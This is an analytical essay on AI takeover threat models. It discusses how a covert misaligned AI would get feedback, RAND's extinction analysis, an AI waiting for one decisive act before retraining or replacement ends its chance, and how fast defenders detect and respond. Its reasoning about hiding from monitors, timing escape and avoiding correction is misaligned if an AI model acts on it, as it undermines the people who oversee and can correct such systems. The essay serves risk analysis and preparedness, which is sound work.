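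The planner can recover much of this loss if the slow step doesn't depend on the others. If it starts the slow step first and works on the others at the same time, it has time for a second attempt and succeeds 91% of the time. Making two attempts at the slow step at once gives an 89% success rate even when the steps must happen in order, but increases exposure.

Whether a takeover must include slow steps depends on what the AI needs to control. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and networks. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making, and power plant and data centre construction were all automated. They expect this to take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, which anyone can copy almost instantly. They say each major step would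 be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

They also consider the objection that an AI might persuade people to build these things for it. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI and developing software against it, as companies already do with fraudulent emails. But this does not address the easier route. People build data centres and automate factories for their own profit, so an AI may not need to persuade anybody.

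In the world that Christiano describes, widespread automation comes before anything goes wrong. The slow physical work would then no longer be part of the covert plan, and the AI could follow its progress through ordinary business news and other public sources that nobody had any reason to falsify. This seriously weakens the argument that physical control requires slow covert steps. However, the AI would depend on other people's timetable and would have to still be in operation when they finished.

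Tkeshelashvili and colleagues go further and expect loss of control to emerge gradually. They describe a passive form, taken from the scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing AI. If no AI has a plan, none needs feedback, so late detection of failures is no reason to think this form less likely.

For an AI that has to carry out physical work, thinking faster saves only the time spent thinking. If a project takes 100 days, 60 for design and 40 waiting for materials to react or equipment to arrive, an AI that designed a thousand times faster would still need just over 40 days. It might save more time by using a more accurate theory, so that it needs fewer experiments, or by running experiments in several laboratories at once. But each experiment would still take as long as the physical process does, and extra laboratories would involve more suppliers, staff and inspectors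 who might notice something suspicious.

Another difficulty is that results that are clear to the planner are often clear to other people. Anyone can tell whether a large factory is working by watching what leaves it, but an intruder who gains access to a computer may be the only one who knows. Digital steps therefore seem to give the best private feedback, while the results of large-scale physical steps tend to be visible to everybody at once.

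### RAND's extinction analysis and its critics

In 2025, a three-person team at the research organisation RAND asked whether an AI that set out to kill every human could succeed. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, but few other analyses have tried to work out what such a plan would require. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change.

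The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, because some people would survive. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. In the full report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team is more cautious and says it could not determine whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out. Deliberate climate change could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but the team found it unclear how AI would help cause this.

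In every case the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. This resembles a plan in which every step must succeed, but three of the four are abilities rather than steps, and the team did not multiply probabilities. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps by accident.

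What counts as "long enough" depends on the slowest work the AI must do in secret. The climate scenario is the most demanding because it involves very large-scale industrial production. The Sociable reports that the AI would have to obscure its intent, its actions and even their effects. The AI would judge its progress by those effects, which scientists around the world would also be measuring.

*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods, and that people can't predict the choices of something much more intelligent than they are. Its main criticism is that RAND should have asked about takeover rather than extinction, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million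 that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which the Observatory says killed 1,150 people. Once an AI was in control, the article argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period. In a comment below the article, its author adds that there would then be no hurry.

Another commenter replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that critics should give a concrete example of a method it had missed. That is a fair defence of RAND's answer to its own question, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a takeover is, because the Observatory is right that taking control requires much less than causing extinction.

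If the AI gains control before it starts the slow work, it has to hide only until then. Afterwards it could work openly, wait for every result and correct its mistakes, and replanning works best under those conditions. Late feedback would be a problem only before the AI gained control, and the steps in that period might be mostly digital.

The Dutch example gives this argument less support than it seems to. The invasion was open, so it isn't evidence of how long an attacker can stay hidden, and the surrender was a very clear sign of success. The occupiers lost control five years later, after spending much of the occupation hunting people who were hiding from them. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would face a similar problem, because it could see that they were obeying but not whether they were also preparing to resist.

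### Waiting for one decisive act

The slow and unclear steps would matter less to an AI that did nothing suspicious until it could win with a single act. Christiano gives a reason to expect something like this. When people catch an AI taking a half-measure, they start checking more carefully, so the half-measure was a mistake from the AI's point of view. He expects systems to make some of these mistakes, and then either stop misbehaving or learn which behaviour people are likely to detect. He therefore thinks people may well not see small offences escalate steadily into large ones.

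Training could give an AI some of the feedback about discovery that it would lack during a real plan. But this feedback might be misleading, because if developers don't penalise everything they notice, the AI will mistake some of what they notice for things they miss.

Waiting helps the AI only if the improvement in its odds of success outweighs the risk of losing its chance in the meantime. Suppose an attempt today would succeed 20% of the time, and an attempt in two years would succeed 90% of the time. In any month before then, a rival, retraining or a replacement model could end the opportunity.

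| Monthly risk of losing the chance | Overall odds if the AI waits two years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 7% |

Waiting is better than acting now only if the monthly risk is below about 6%. If people's defences also improved, so that the later attempt would succeed only half the time, the limit would be just under 4%.

Nobody knows the monthly risk, but competition could make it high. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading company has two strong rivals only one month behind it. If an AI waited two years in such a race, many newer systems would arrive, some perhaps with goals incompatible with its own. It could try to join forces with them, but it would have trouble checking their loyalty. Developers may also replace a model well within two years, regardless of what they think of its goals.

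Other changes would favour waiting. People may hand over more of the economy and more of the monitoring to AI, which would make the final act easier and leave humans with fewer signals to check themselves. An AI whose developers had no plans to retrain or replace it could wait for this. Late detection gives little protection against such an AI, because its plan would have few earlier steps that could fail.

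Before the decisive act, the AI would still have to judge whether it was strong enough to succeed, without having tested itself against the people it meant to defeat. Today's models tend to overestimate their chances of success on much simpler tasks. A more capable AI might judge itself better and might rehearse in simulations, but it could confirm that judgment only by making the attempt.

One act might not be enough for a takeover. According to Scientific American, RAND concluded that extinction would require follow-up actions even after society had begun to collapse. An AI that wanted only control would also have to find out who was still resisting. It could gather this information openly because it would no longer need secrecy by then, but reports might be hard to get in a damaged world.

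### Defenders also learn late

A planner with poor feedback can still win if its opponents take even longer to learn what is happening. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies have no agreed list of warning signs and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on monitoring by developers and on tests before release, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. The paper warns that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

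People who see the damage may still not know its cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that current capabilities would not be enough to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so widely.

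The participants in the exercise met when the attack was already under way, so the exercise doesn't show how they would have handled an early warning. Still, their difficulty resembles that of the testers on the network full of decoys, who could see that their attacks were failing but not why.

What counts is the time the plan needs compared with the time the defenders need to respond. Suppose that a plan takes T weeks, that defenders have a 5% chance each week of discovering it, and that they need R weeks after the discovery to stop it. They succeed only if they discover it in the first T − R weeks, which happens with probability

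1 − 0.95^(T − R)

Defenders' chance of detecting a 20-week plan in time to stop it is 64% if they can respond at once, 40% if they need ten weeks and 10% if they need 18. If late feedback adds five weeks to the plan, the 40% rises to 54%. Defenders would gain exactly as much by responding five weeks sooner. Delaying the planner therefore helps defenders little if they take months to act on what they find.

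Recent cases suggest that AI companies can take a long time to discover attacks by AI agents. Anthropic took months to find the earliest break-ins by its models, and OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face only after most of the agents had stopped running. Both companies have had reason to monitor more closely since then.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of six warning levels to help people respond sooner. At level 1, the warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in ordinary use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5 control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The scale is more useful against an AI that makes many small attempts, because each failure gives defenders more evidence, than against one that waits, which might cause no incidents in ordinary use before it attempts a takeover. Defenders would then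 have to rely on level 1 evidence. Christiano expects researchers to get clear experimental evidence in advance if the problems he describes are real.

Defenders can shorten R before they discover anything. Participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe wanted a detailed response plan in place before a crisis, and Somani and colleagues recommend regular drills and containment measures that people can use quickly. This preparation also makes it less dangerous to conceal a discovery, because defenders who can stop a plan within hours can watch it for longer before they have to act.
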